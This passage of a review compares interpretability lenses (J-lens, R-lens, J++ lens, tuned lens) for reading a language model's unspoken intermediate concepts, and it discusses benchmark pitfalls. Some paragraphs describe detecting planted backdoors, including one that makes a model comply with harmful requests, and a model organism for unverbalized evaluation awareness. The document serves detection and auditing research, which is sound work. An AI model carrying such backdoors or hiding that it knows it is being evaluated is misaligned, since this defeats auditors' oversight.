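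Sushi is associated with Japan in almost any text, so an early "Japan" could appear even if the model hasn't started on the question. The researchers therefore ablated each lens's direction for the unspoken step in 30 multihop questions, sampling eight answers before and after. Ablating the R-lens direction usually lowered accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

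That is better evidence than the readouts, but it tests something slightly different. The ablations changed the activation at the second-to-last token of the prompt, which in this example would be "originated", not "sushi". Removing one direction may also disturb an activation more than removing another, regardless of what the directions represent.

### Is the J++ lens still untrained?

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine several of these ideas in the J++ lens, whose matrix is a weighted sum of the Jacobians averaged within eight clusters of activations:

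$$J^{++}_\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

They also use the R-lens's backward pass and remove spurious tokens from the finished readout. They report that in practice the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe fitting the J++ lens's weights on questions with a known unspoken step. For a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the fitting adjusts the weights so that the lens shows "heart". So unlike the J-lens, the J++ lens needs labels and a target to match, and calling it untrained would be misleading.

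It is only lightly trained, however. The fitting sets eight numbers per layer, compared with about 16.8 million for a tuned lens on activations with 4,096 coordinates. Eight weights can't encode the fact that the organ that pumps blood is the heart, because they can only strengthen, weaken or reverse Jacobians that came from the model. A fixed rule for dropping bad clusters might achieve much of the same effect without labels.

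The labels matter more for the scoring. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds unspoken steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, in an update whose results they describe as preliminary. But they fitted the weights to find unspoken steps, so a different kind of test would be more convincing. Removing spurious tokens also improves the ranks, because every word below a removed token moves up one place. The same filter would help any lens.

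Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the lenses on backdoors, which were unrelated to the J++ lens's fitting tasks. They used each lens to turn differences between two models' weights into words. The J++ lens ranked the target word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings, although its Jacobians came from 64 prompts and the J-lens's from 300. The lenses differ in their clusters, weights and backward pass, so the result doesn't show how much the learned weights contributed.

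When the researchers applied the lenses to differences in activations, both the J-lens and the J++ lens helped with backdoors that produce a fixed reply or steer toward a topic, but not with one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The J-lens did not always help where the logit lens already ranked the target word first.

### Small models, and cases where a trained lens wins

Results on small models are mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the earliest layer, and the rank reached single digits only at the last layer. Increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 hardly changed this. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens came last on a similar test to ranking the model's answer, which could explain part of the result. But according to the post,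 the J-lens also lost on a task where its theory predicts an advantage.

*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter on a personal website, reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of prompts in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. On association, the J-lens scored 0.053 and the logit lens 0.003, a ratio of almost 18, but the chapter rightly warns that neither lens detects much on a task this hard for so small a model. A score near zero may mean that the lens missed the concept or that the model never formed it. Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly helps to separate these causes, but a model can sometimes reach the right answer without forming the intermediate concept.

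Trained lenses are most clearly useful for studying how a prediction develops. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens for this, and Pettyjohn and colleagues have since extended such lenses to much larger models, partly by computing the loss on only part of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Small, using only the model's 256 most likely tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, while the divergence at the final layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. Pettyjohn and colleagues treat the two kinds of lens as complementary, with the J-lens describing what an activation represents locally and a trained lens recovering the eventual output.

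They also compared the standard tuned lens with a differently built one that has the same number of parameters in its matrix. The two matched the model's output almost equally well, with average divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but their top words agreed only 79% of the time. So for about one readout in five, the top word a researcher sees depends on which of the two lenses they trained.

For some questions the choice of lens hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in an exploratory check on 100 prompts, and the change seemed to make no significant difference. The study used the lens to measure a broad pattern across layers, where errors in single words can average out. They can't average out when someone uses a lens to find out what one activation contains.

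### Reading lists of words

A prompt of 100 tokens gives 6,000 readouts in a model with 60 layers, and taking the ten highest-ranked words from each gives a list of 60,000 words. In a list that long, a reader can find a few words to fit almost any account of what the model is doing. A published example is more informative if the researchers chose the word, the position and the range of layers in advance and report how high the word ranks on unrelated prompts.

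Choosing the words in advance doesn't entirely remove the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts taken just before a model's reply to predict whether the model would write a particular marker. The median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531 with Anthropic's readout, close to guessing, and 0.717 with an extended word list. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the two readouts scored 0.542 and 0.777. Both used the same lens, so a researcher who had tried only the first list might have concluded that the lens couldn't detect the behaviour.

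Names and phrases that span several tokens need extra rules. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies AI agents that give in to a majority, looks up the first token of each main word in a name and keeps the best rank. It skips generic words such as "University" and removes tokens that appear in more than one of the names being compared. These rules are sensible, but a longer name is more likely to rank highly by chance because more of its tokens are checked. If an irrelevant token has a 1% chance of ranking highly, a name with three such tokens has an almost 3% chance that at least one will. The six standard sets avoid this by using only concepts that fit in one token, so their scores leave out the concepts that a basic lens can't name.

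The benchmarks are also limited because they measure only how often a known word appears in a lens's list. An auditor doesn't know the right word in advance and has to decide which of the listed words mean anything. If the right word is always tenth and the nine above it are irrelevant, the lens gets a perfect score for finding the concept in the top ten, even though nine in ten of its words are misleading.

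Counting trash tokens partly measures this, but it isn't always obvious which tokens are trash. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* found that "gcd", for greatest common divisor, appears in J-lens readouts when Qwen3.6-27B works out a least common multiple. For 27 and 90, the model can multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor, 9, to get 270. When the researchers swapped the 9 for a 3, the answer changed to 810, as this method would give. Similarly, a Chinese phrase meaning "most likely" appears before the model hedges.

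A benchmark that looks for a word chosen in advance would give a lens no credit for showing such tokens, and a filter for spurious tokens could delete them. The R-lens post counts a Chinese word for "locking" as trash but treats a Chinese phrase for "what is this?" as a sign that the model is working on a question. Both judgements may be right, but it took an intervention to show that "gcd" was more than a stray token.

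Even the backdoor test, which neither the J-lens nor the J++ lens was built for, relies on knowing the target word in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew it because they had planted the backdoor. They call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector. A real auditor wouldn't know the word and would have to read the lists, group related words by meaning, or give them to a language model. Each of these steps can introduce errors that the rank a lens gives a known word doesn't measure.
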